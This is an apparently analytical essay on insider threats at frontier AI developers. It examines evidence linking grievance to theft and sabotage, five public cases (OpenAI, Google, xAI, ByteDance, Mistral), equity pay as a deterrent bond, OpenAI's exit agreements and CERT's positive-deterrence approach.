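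Schneier (2013), in *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program*, quotes an account of an FBI prediction system that was "statistically worse than random" at finding bad behavior. Current language models can recognize sarcasm and veiled complaints that older software missed, but reading emails more accurately helps only if future offenders write differently from the many other people who are angry. According to MITRE's *Sentiment Analysis Research*, mature insider threat programs are not interested in general disgruntlement because it is not specific enough.

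A model's accuracy in testing can also mislead. If half of the people in the test sample are offenders, and a system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, nine in ten of the people it flags will be offenders. Among the 5,000 employees, fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags would be offenders. Twitchell and Fuller recommend Bayesian analysis, which takes the base rate into account, for security problems with high uncertainty.

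### What reviews say about the field

Reviews of research on insider psychology find that it has little solid theory behind it. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2024) examined 82 peer-reviewed papers, most of them from computer science. The papers drew on many theories, including deterrence theory, which holds that people weigh rewards against punishments, and social bond theory, which holds that attachment to an organization restrains them. Social exchange theory, which holds that employees repay an employer for how it treats them, comes closest to the idea that grievance leads to harm.

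In an extended version of *SoK*, Saddiqa and Ruohonen (2025) judged the theories, methods and data too diverse to combine in a meta-analysis. They found that claims that unfairly treated employees turn malicious "often rely on theoretical models that have not been rigorously tested".

This criticism is fair for serious insider offenses but too harsh for minor ones. The search covered papers that mentioned both insider threats and psychology, so it would have missed most research on organizational justice, which did test the link between unfairness and minor misconduct.

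The evidence for alternatives to fair treatment is not much better. Personnel security is the field that manages the risk from trusted staff, and Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many of its established practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". They consider the field immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security. A developer that rejects fair treatment as an unproven defense should therefore apply the same standard to psychological screening and behavioral risk scores.

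## Insider incidents at AI developers

Insider cases at AI developers are too few for statistics like CERT's. Five cases that became public between 2024 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare, although a criminal court has convicted only one of the people involved.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked as an engineer on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder attached to a television in a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras had filmed Alfozan on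 several earlier dates near the room, which he was not authorized to use. Federal agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

OpenAI says that it lost no model weights, source code or customer data in the incident. It also says that it used its own models to understand the device and identify who had planted it (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). The alleged recording may still have been serious, because executives can reveal a training method or a research result in conversation, and limits on who can copy the weights don't prevent that.

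Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will begin on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Officials called the case a matter of national security from the start, but their first statements alleged no motive and did not claim that a foreign government had directed the engineer. In an October 18 filing opposing his release, they alleged that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes their view that he may have wanted to improve "his own business prospects", to help a foreign government, or both.

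Much of the argument over Alfozan's release concerned the one-way flights to Saudi Arabia he had booked for October 12. His lawyers said that the family planned to spend his two months of paternity leave there, and that he was weeks away from becoming an American citizen (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). They also pointed out that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the devices. Prosecutors replied that his wife and son had left the day after his arrest on new tickets bought by a Saudi military official. On October 19, a judge ordered him held.

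Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. If so, the defense's point about timing is weaker, because he may have started recording before he bought the tickets. Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to an online storage service and photographing confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

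Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, includes the defense's claim that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. It also reports that prosecutors say many recordings include discussions of what may be trade secrets. Both statements can be true, because a recording may contain a trade secret without showing what its maker meant to do with it. CNBC also reported that Alfozan was a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm, which fits the theory about business prospects but doesn't prove it.

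On November 24 the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked for an order returning him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives December 3 as the hearing date for that request.

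Neither of the motives prosecutors have suggested is a grievance. Someone a foreign project keeps trying to recruit may have plenty of reasons to collect information without resenting his employer. The trial may not establish his motive, since prosecutors can prove illegal recording without proving why he did it.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Linwei Ding is the only convicted insider of the five. Google hired him in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centers, and his job gave him access to confidential technical files. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than 1,000 of them to a personal account. They described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running models. The secrets in the indictment therefore concern the infrastructure for building frontier models rather than model weights.

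Within weeks of the first copies, a company in Beijing offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. He later founded his own AI company in China while still employed by Google, and told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google did not notice Ding's copying until December 2023, when it detected further uploads he had made from China. He told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had kept no confidential files. Later that month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his startup. It searched his earlier activity only then, and found the rest of the copies, the oldest of which were about 19 months old.

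A grand jury first indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors added economic espionage charges, as Hoodline's *San Francisco Jury Set To Grill Ex-Google Engineer* (2025) reported. His lawyers argued that files open to thousands of Google employees were not secret. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of espionage. The law allows up to 10 years in prison for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count.

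Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote about helping China match other countries' computing infrastructure. They did not have to show that any official had asked him to steal.

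Ding's motives of making money, starting a business and helping a foreign state are hard to separate, because his business needed investors and the state wanted businesses like it. Grievance played no visible part. Ding said he wanted a record of his work, which resembles the sense of ownership that CERT found among entitled independents, but he said this to an investigator who had just caught him. His career otherwise follows a familiar route for ambitious engineers. Anthony Levandowski, for example, took files on self-driving cars when he left Google to start a company.

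### Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the early engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its model, Grok. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files to a personal device in July, shortly before resigning to take a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he had also sold nearly $7 million of its stock that summer.

xAI says it discovered the copying about two weeks after he resigned, during a review of security logs. It also says that Li admitted in a meeting, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files and tried to hide it. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection, and temporarily barred him from work on generative AI at OpenAI. An order of this kind preserves the evidence and limits possible damage while a case proceeds. It is not a finding that he did what xAI alleges.

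xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of luring away employees to get at xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 without letting xAI amend its complaint again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains that xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from its former employees. This ruling concerns OpenAI's conduct, so it leaves open whether Li took anything.

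xAI alleges that Li took the files to get a better start at a new job. Its account of the stock sale is compatible with that motive, but people about to leave a private company often sell shares when they can, so the sale alone is not a sign of bad intent. If the rest of xAI's account is right, Li took the files after the company had made him rich. Under equity theory, he could still have felt underpaid compared with colleagues or with what rivals were offering. xAI had little reason to look for such a feeling and no reason to mention it in a complaint.

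In October 2026, OpenAI made a claim about device files and Apple denied it. A disputed claim is weak evidence of what any employee did, and even weaker evidence of why they did it.

### The intern at ByteDance

The only case with a reported grievance is also the only case of sabotage. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for deliberately interfering with model training in a research project. The intern, a graduate student, worked in the team that develops technology for ByteDance's advertising and other commercial products. He had legitimate access to the team's shared computers and code, and the company accuses him of tampering with code to disrupt his colleagues' work.

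Posts on Chinese social media claimed that he had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said the sabotage had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. In November 2024 it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

Chinese news outlets reported that the intern resented how his team allocated resources, and ByteDance reportedly gave the same motive in a notice to its staff. The notice makes the claim more credible than rumor, but it is still the account of an employer that was suing him. He reportedly denied the sabotage and blamed others. ByteDance may also have preferred to attribute months of disrupted research to one intern's resentment rather than face questions about why an intern was able to disrupt it.

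If the account is right, the grievance concerned distributive justice, but the resource in dispute was probably computing power, which a higher salary would not have given him. Researchers at every AI developer compete for computing power, and those who get it can publish results or ship models that others can't, so a manager's decision about it may matter more to a researcher's career than a bonus. A developer could respond by explaining how it allots computing power and letting researchers appeal.

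The intern had other prospects. Weeks after ByteDance sued him, a paper on image generation that he wrote as lead author with ByteDance colleagues won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. If ByteDance's account is true, having good prospects elsewhere does not always prevent retaliation.

### The Mistral model

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of an unfamiliar language model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only as a paid service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

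Mensch said that the copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file. He did not explain how Mistral had identified the source. Mistral made no public attempt to punish anyone, and Mensch joked on the model's page that the poster might consider crediting Mistral. He had reason to be relaxed, because Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published, and was about to release a better model.

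This is the only one of the five cases in which weights got out, and the size of the file was not much of an obstacle. The model had about 70 billion weights, which take up about 44 gigabytes if compressed to five bits each, a small fraction of the terabytes that a frontier model can occupy. Limits on how much data can leave a network therefore protect a developer's largest models better than its small or compressed ones.

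The leaker also did not work for Mistral. A developer does not set pay, hear complaints or decide promotions for its customers' employees, so Mistral could not have prevented this leak by treating its own staff more fairly. If Mensch's description is accurate, the leaker acted out of enthusiasm and may not have wanted to hurt anybody. The person who leaked Meta's first LLaMA model probably did not work for Meta either. The model's weights appeared on an online forum in March 2023, about a week after Meta began to share them with approved researchers.

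### What five cases can support

In none of the five cases did an employee steal the weights of a current frontier model, which is what developers fear most. Only the Mistral leak involved weights, and they were not those of a leading model. Three of the other cases concern technical files or conversations, and the fourth concerns disrupted training.

Evidence of a new business and benefit to a foreign state persuaded a jury in Ding's case. Prosecutors suspect something similar of Alfozan, and xAI alleges that Li wanted to take its secrets to a new job. The one reported grievance is that of the intern accused of sabotage. CERT also found in older cases that sabotage usually followed a grievance and the theft of company secrets usually did not. Of the five, the intern most resembles Joshua Schulte, who also lost out in a dispute inside his team.

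The match with the older cases is encouraging but could easily be luck. A third of CERT's entitled independents had shown dissatisfaction. If the same were true of people who take or leak secrets from AI developers, there would still be about a 20% chance, or (2/3)⁴, that none of the people in four unrelated cases had shown it. Grievance could therefore still contribute to a sizable minority of thefts, even though none was visible in these four cases.

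Some grievances may also have gone unreported. Information about the AI cases comes mostly from prosecutors, companies and journalists, who were not studying fairness. A prosecutor needs to show what the accused did and intended. A company that sues a departing engineer wants to show that a rival stood to gain, and would rather not tell the court it had treated the engineer badly. Public accounts could easily make an unhappy employee who later took files for a new job look merely ambitious.

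A larger problem, as with CERT's files, is that insiders who steal quietly may never be caught. Each of the five incidents came to light because the insider left evidence: a device, uploads, security logs, broken training runs or a public post. If each theft of weights had a 20% chance of becoming public, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) that three thefts all stayed hidden. The absence of a known theft of frontier weights is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

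Companies also choose which cases to make public, and the choice may depend on the motive. Suppose half of all grievance-driven acts become public, because they tend to break things, but only a tenth of other acts do. One public case with a grievance would then represent two actual cases, and four without would represent 40, so grievance would be involved in about 5% of the total. But companies may settle quietly with angry employees, while prosecutors publicize thefts linked to foreign countries. If the two rates were reversed, the same five cases would represent ten with a grievance and eight without, so the share would be about 56%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

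In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong. Such disputes also make incidents hard to count, because a list that included all of them would contain more grievances but a smaller share of clear offenses.

The cases are more useful as examples of the threats a defense must address. On the public evidence, a program that looked for angry employees would have had no grounds to flag Ding, Li or Alfozan, and it could not have monitored the customer's employee at all. Better treatment of employees might have prevented the alleged sabotage at ByteDance, if the reported motive is right, but it seems much less likely that it would have kept Ding from starting a company with Google's technology.

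| Case | Role and access | Taken or damaged | Motive | Sign of grievance | How it came to light | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Product engineer with no authority to use the room | Allegedly recordings of confidential meetings; no weights, according to OpenAI | Prosecutors suggest business prospects, help for a foreign government, or both | None alleged | Staff found a recorder | Pleaded not guilty; released on bond, which prosecutors oppose; trial set for January 20, 2027 |
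| Linwei Ding, Google | Software engineer with access to technical files | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and supercomputers | His own company, and benefit to China | None visible | Google detected uploads, then learned of his startup | Convicted on 14 counts in January 2026 |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Engineer who worked on training Grok | Allegedly confidential files | Allegedly a new job at OpenAI | None alleged | Review of security logs | Civil suit filed in August 2025; temporary restrictions from September 2025 |
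| Intern, ByteDance | Graduate student with access to shared computers and code | Allegedly disrupted training runs | Reportedly retaliation | Reported resentment over how the team allotted resources | Company investigation of disrupted training | Dismissed in August 2024; sued for 8 million yuan that November |
| Customer's employee, Mistral | Early access to a model | Weights of an older model, published online | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | None reported | Users recognized the model's answers | No public legal action |

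## Pay and equity as protection against insiders

Frontier AI developers pay many of their researchers partly in shares, which can be worth millions of dollars. Employees who would lose that money if caught stealing model weights have a strong reason not to, so high pay might protect the weights even from employees who resent the company. But employees also compare their pay with their colleagues', so a package large enough to deter one person from stealing can anger another who is paid less.

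### Pay as a bond

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed a form of pay to keep police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. A new officer would pay an entrance fee as a bond, receive roughly the interest on it each year as extra salary, and get the fee back as a pension. An officer dismissed for corruption would forfeit the fee. The pension matters because extra salary can't deter someone who is about to retire and has no more salary to lose.

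Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, applied similar reasoning to employees whose effort is hard to observe. Dismissal doesn't frighten people who can walk into an equally good job the next day. Employers therefore pay more than the going rate, and the unemployment that results makes dismissal costly. In lecture slides on the model, Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, derives what keeping a job is worth to an employee, compared with being out of work:

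value of the job = yearly advantage ÷ (*r* + *b* + *a*)

The yearly advantage is the wage minus both the cost of the effort and whatever the person would receive while unemployed. *r* is the interest rate, *b* is the yearly rate at which people lose such jobs for unrelated reasons, and *a* is the rate at which unemployed people find new ones.

Suppose Omar, the less well-paid engineer in the earlier example, has a yearly advantage of $300,000, with *r* at 5% and *b* at 15%. If he would need two years on average to find an equally good job, *a* is 0.5 and his current job is worth about $430,000 to him. If he would need three months, *a* is 4 and the job is worth about $71,000. The risk of losing a salary is therefore a weak deterrent for sought-after AI researchers, unless the offense would keep everyone from hiring them again, in which case *a* is 0 and Omar's job is worth $1.5 million.

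Shares can put far more at stake. Employers rarely ask new staff to post a bond, and pay that rises with length of service is an imperfect substitute because newcomers have built up little to lose. Akerlof and Katz found that in several simplified cases a firm does better to pay a premium than to tolerate early shirking. Shares that vest over four years largely avoid the newcomer problem, since someone who has just joined still has nearly the whole grant to lose.

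### How much must be at stake

An employee who cares only about money will refrain from a theft if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* is the value of the equity and other things the employee would then lose, and *G* is the gain.

Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $20 million for a model's weights, and the engineer keeps the money whether or not the company finds out. If the chance of detection is 50%, the engineer must stand to lose more than $40 million if caught for the sale to lose money on average. That threshold falls to $25 million if the chance is 80% and rises to $200 million if it is 10%. If the engineer would also lose the payment when caught, the threshold at a 50% chance would be $20 million.

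The stake can include more than shares. An engineer who would pay $25 million to avoid prison and the end of their career needs only a little more than $15 million in equity to have enough at stake. Deterrence depends on how likely the engineer thinks detection is, so monitoring has no deterrent effect if nobody knows about it.

Bonding each person with a $40 million equity stake would cost $1.2 billion for 30 people and $40 billion for 1,000, although a developer may already be granting some of that equity to attract staff.

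In theory, an employer could save money by making the penalty for misconduct enormous and rarely checking for it. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* traces this idea to a 1974 paper by the economist James Mirrlees and calls it the "burn them in oil" solution. The law does not let governments impose such penalties, because people expect punishments to fit the crime. Employers have even less power to punish, since they can usually withhold only what they have not yet paid and must go to court or arbitration for the rest.

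People also care about things other than money. If *M* is the value an employee places on staying loyal, and *R* is the value of the satisfaction they would get from revenge, the condition becomes

*p* × *L* + *M* > *G* + *R*

The engineer with the $20 million offer has a 50% chance of being caught. If the engineer values loyalty at $5 million and revenge at nothing, a stake of just over $30 million is enough to deter the theft. If a bitter dispute destroys that loyalty and makes revenge worth $5 million, the stake must be just over $50 million.

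No employer could measure these amounts, but the condition implies that loyalty matters more relative to equity when detection is less likely. At a 50% chance of detection, $1 million of loyalty deters theft as much as $2 million of equity. At 10%, it deters theft as much as $10 million of equity. If fair treatment increases loyalty, it should therefore be most valuable where theft is hardest to detect.

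### What weakens the bond

Equity gives an employee much less to lose from theft than its total value suggests. Lena's 100,000 shares are worth $8 million at $80 each. After three years, three-quarters of them have vested, so if the company dismissed her for theft, she would automatically lose only the unvested $2 million. A leak could also lower the price of the shares she keeps, but if it cut the company's value by a tenth, she would lose at most $800,000.

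Employees who sell their shares lose even that interest. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. The company had reportedly authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, so many people chose to keep shares they could have sold. A stock market listing makes selling easier still, though employees usually have to wait about six months. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic had reportedly hired lawyers by December 2025 to prepare for a listing, and it was making securities filings by November 2026.

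Selling equity can have security benefits as well as drawbacks. An employee who is rich on paper but can't afford a house may resent the company, and a sale removes that complaint. The cash may also make a bribe less tempting.

Letting shares vest sooner only partly weakens equity as a deterrent to theft. In December 2025 OpenAI reportedly stopped requiring new employees to stay for six months before any of their shares vested. Someone who leaves after five months now keeps five months' worth, but a thief would still lose the unvested shares.

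A competitor can also replace the unvested shares an employee gives up by leaving. This is common in recruitment, so the shares do little to keep someone a rival badly wants. They deter theft only if the company discovers it before the employee has moved, or if the new employer would withdraw its offer on learning of it.

Finally, the bond does little to deter people who are not acting for money. An agent who is acting because a foreign government has threatened their family, or a researcher who believes the public should have the weights, may be willing to lose the shares.

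### Anthony Levandowski's bonus

Anthony Levandowski had much more than $40 million at stake. He worked on Google's self-driving car from 2009, and Google tied the pay of the project's early members to the project's value rather than the company's. The Independent reported that Google set aside bonuses and equity for them and later applied a multiplier based on the project's valuation. One person's multiplier was 16, and Levandowski's bonus was $120 million.

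On December 11, 2015, Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 of the project's files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, he moved them to his personal laptop three days later. He resigned in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company. In April, Uber agreed to buy Otto for $680 million in stock.

He had not yet received any of his $120 million bonus when he downloaded the files. Jalopnik's *Uber Now Says Its Former Engineer Actually Did Steal* quotes a court filing in which Uber said that $50 million was due in October but did not arrive until December 31. Google paid the remaining $70 million in August 2016. If Google had discovered the download immediately, it could have tried to withhold the entire bonus.

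Uber's offer weakened this bond in two ways. Levandowski received 5.3 million Uber stock units, which a lawyer for Waymo, formerly Google's car project, valued at more than $250 million (Fortune, 2017). Uber also agreed, with conditions, to cover certain legal claims against him. IndustryWeek described a similar promise in the fine print of his employment contract.

Even so, the theft looks like a bad bargain. Levandowski might well have got the same deal from Uber for his knowledge alone, so the files may have added little. In his plea agreement he accepted that a reasonable estimate of Google's loss from the one file he admitted stealing was up to $1.5 million. If he stood to gain about that much, and expected that being caught would cost him the $70 million still outstanding, even a 3% chance of being caught should have deterred him. Perhaps he thought the chance was lower, or never made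 the calculation. Either is a problem for an employer that relies on people to weigh a large bonus against the gain from a theft.

He may also have had a grievance about the bonus itself. Uber argued that he took the files to make sure Google paid him in full. If so, the bonus gave him a reason to take them instead of deterring him. But Uber was defending itself against Waymo's lawsuit and needed an explanation that didn't involve Uber. Waymo replied that he had met Uber executives on the day of the download, and Gizmodo reported Waymo's claim that he had been meeting them since May 2015, months before any of the bonus was due.

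Levandowski's guilty plea does not settle the question. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he admitted taking a weekly progress report to benefit himself and Uber, and prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts. He also admitted downloading thousands of other files, but the announcement gives no motive for those downloads.

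The penalties against Levandowski came slowly, and other people bore or removed much of them. Google took him to arbitration in October 2016, accusing him of building a competing company and recruiting Google's staff while he collected the bonus. Google won in December 2019, and in March 2020 a court confirmed that he owed $179 million. He filed for bankruptcy the same day. Uber's lawyers accused him of sheltering more than $66 million from creditors, according to FreightWaves' *Uber, judge skeptical of Levandowski's tactics to protect wealth from creditors*.

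Uber had refused to cover the judgment, but in 2022 it settled by agreeing to pay Google a "substantial portion" of the $120 million, according to The Star's *Uber settles Waymo litigation in saga that Drew in Thiel, Trump* (2022). Levandowski guaranteed Google between $25 million and $30 million, about a sixth of the judgment, according to the *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (2022) that his lawyers, Keller Benvenutti Kim, filed in the bankruptcy case.

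In August 2020 a judge sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison. According to The Robot Report, the judge refused a lighter sentence because it would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets". President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

Levandowski's colleagues did not steal, but several veterans received such large bonuses in late 2015 that they no longer needed the job. People familiar with the project told The Independent that this contributed to a wave of departures. By the end of 2016, a more uniform pay structure had replaced the old one.

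### Learning what colleagues earn

Large individual packages also affect people who don't get them. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, tested this at three University of California campuses after a newspaper put all state employees' salaries online. They emailed a random selection of staff about the website and surveyed everyone a few days later. Their main analysis covered 6,411 people.

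The email raised the share of people who had used the website from 19% to almost 50%. Most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department. Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were "very likely" to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth. It did not raise satisfaction among people paid more than the median.

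These averages include many people who never looked at the website. If the email affected only the people it prompted to look, it made about 15% of the lower-paid people in that group very likely to start job hunting. The effect was strongest among the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and people's pay rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap. So when a company gives a few people enormous packages, their colleagues may be upset more by their own drop in rank than by the size of the packages.

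Only about a fifth of employees answered Card and colleagues' survey, which measured attitudes and intentions rather than misconduct. The results also suggest that employers gain from keeping pay secret, since disclosure upset some employees without pleasing others. AI developers would find it hard to keep pay secret, because researchers talk to each other and newspapers report the largest offers.

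Another experiment suggests that explaining pay differences can work better than hiding them. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) employed Indian manufacturing workers for a month and randomly assigned production units to one of two pay schemes. In some units everyone received the same daily wage, while in others workers who had been more productive at the start received more.

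Unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points when workers could not easily see how productive their colleagues were. Workers earned a daily wage, so those who stayed away presumably gave up money. Unequal pay also made coworkers worse at cooperating, even when cooperation would have benefited them. Unequal pay had no discernible effect on output, attendance or cooperation when workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more.

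AI research looks more like the work in which productivity is hard to see. Dozens of people may contribute to a training run, and a failed experiment may save the company more money than a successful one. Managers will find it hard to justify a tenfold difference in pay if they can't point to a difference in output. Neither study measured theft or sabotage, though, and staying home from work is a much milder reaction than copying a model.

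### Meta's offers and its competitors' responses

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to recruit leading researchers for a new AI laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed this description, saying that such sums were not simple signing bonuses and that only a few senior people could expect them. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly accepted a package of about $250 million over four years.

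Under the bond model, Deitke would have an exceptionally strong reason not to steal from Meta while most of his pay package was still to come. Engineers who sat near him and earned a hundredth as much would have no such reason, though they might have the same access, and some might consider the difference in pay unfair. A developer that pays people according to how badly rivals want them does not necessarily put the largest bonds on those who could do the most damage. Administrators who manage storage and permissions, for example, can have more direct access to the weights than a famous scientist.

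As part of its response, OpenAI reportedly gave special awards in August 2025 to about 1,000 people in research and engineering, roughly a third of its staff, with the largest worth several million dollars. It spread the payments over two years, so recipients stood to lose money if they left or misbehaved. The other two-thirds learned that the company did not think them worth a special effort to keep. In June, Mark Chen, then the chief research officer, had told researchers that he would fight to keep them, but not in a way that was unfair to others.

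Anthropic refused to match individual offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2025 that the company assigned employees to levels and did not negotiate pay within them, and that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Meta happened to pick them. Higher pay would give the most sought-after employees more to lose by betraying the company, and this policy gives up some of that protection to avoid a grievance among the rest. It also risks losing those employees and the knowledge they would take with them.

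No public evidence shows which approach produces fewer insider incidents. But the experiment in India gives some support to Amodei's reasoning, because colleagues can infer little from an outside offer about how much more someone contributes.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A developer can try to strengthen the bond by making vested shares forfeitable too. OpenAI's exit agreements did this, but to stop former employees from criticizing the company.

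Piper (2024) revealed in the May 2024 Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing all the equity they had already earned, which was worth millions of dollars for many of them.

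Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its models became more powerful, had refused to sign. He believed this would cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is unusually clear evidence that some people are willing to give up most of their wealth over a principle.

Altman responded publicly the day after the article appeared. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity, said he had not known about it, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed"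 as head of OpenAI.

Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. One, dated April 10, 2023, showed that Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that managed employees' equity. Business Insider reported that several passages in these papers gave OpenAI sweeping power over the shares. Other senior executives had signed documents too, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Altman may have signed without reading closely, but that gave employees little reassurance.

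The documents also showed that OpenAI had pressured departing employees by giving some only a week to decide and warning at least one who hesitated that people who didn't sign might be excluded from future share sales. Because OpenAI was private, these sales were almost the only way to turn shares into money, so the company could make someone's equity nearly worthless for years without canceling any of it.

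OpenAI backed down on May 23, less than a week after the first article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the company's message to former employees, which said that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, the company also told CNBC that it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where the ban was mutual.

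The clause, which OpenAI used to keep people quiet, fixed a real weakness in equity as a bond, because vested shares otherwise do nothing to restrain people who have left. But it broke most rules of fair procedure. Staff who had accepted lower salaries in return for equity learned only on leaving that the company might take it back, and they had little time to get advice and no independent person to appeal to. Because the clause penalised speaking out, it fell hardest on people who already had moral objections to the company. No one is known to have stolen or sabotaged anything over it, but somebody gave the documents to a journalist, and the clause seems to have helped provoke that leak.

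A developer could write a narrower clause and explain it to employees when it grants the shares. They would forfeit the shares for theft or sabotage, but not for criticism or reports to regulators, and an arbitrator or a court would decide each case. An independent decision would take longer, and Google waited more than three years for its award against Levandowski, but honest employees would have much less to fear from such a clause.

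## Fair procedures, complaint channels and whistleblowing

Hearing Omar's appeal would cost a developer far less than the $7 million needed to match Lena's shares. Researchers at CERT, which compiled many of the sabotage and theft cases, have argued since 2016 that employers should treat fair procedures and other support for staff as a defense against insider threats.

### Positive deterrence

The researchers later named this approach positive deterrence. Moore, Gardner and Rousseau, in *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, define it as workforce practices that reduce insider risk by serving the interests of both employees and employer. These practices try to make employees want to protect the organization. The paper contrasts them with "command and control", which puts pressure on employees from outside through rules, technical restrictions, monitoring and punishment. By this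 definition, even a generous grant of shares is a form of command and control if an employee would forfeit the shares for theft.

Most of the practices aim to raise perceived organizational support, an employee's belief that the employer values and cares about them. The underlying theory is reciprocity, the idea that people respond to good treatment with loyalty and to bad treatment with harm. According to earlier research that CERT cites, fair treatment has the strongest influence on perceived support. Helpful supervisors, honest communication and flexible working conditions also contribute.

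Moore, Gardner and Rousseau want employers to combine the two approaches. They suggest pairing punishments with a confidential grievance procedure, and monitoring with more autonomy at work. They also want investigators to look for evidence of a suspect's innocence as well as guilt. They argue that people resent limits on their freedom and privacy, so an employer that keeps adding restrictions will eventually lose the goodwill it depends on. They concede in a footnote that positive deterrence also has risks, such as giving employees more power than they are competent to use.

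### Three incidents and 23 questionnaires

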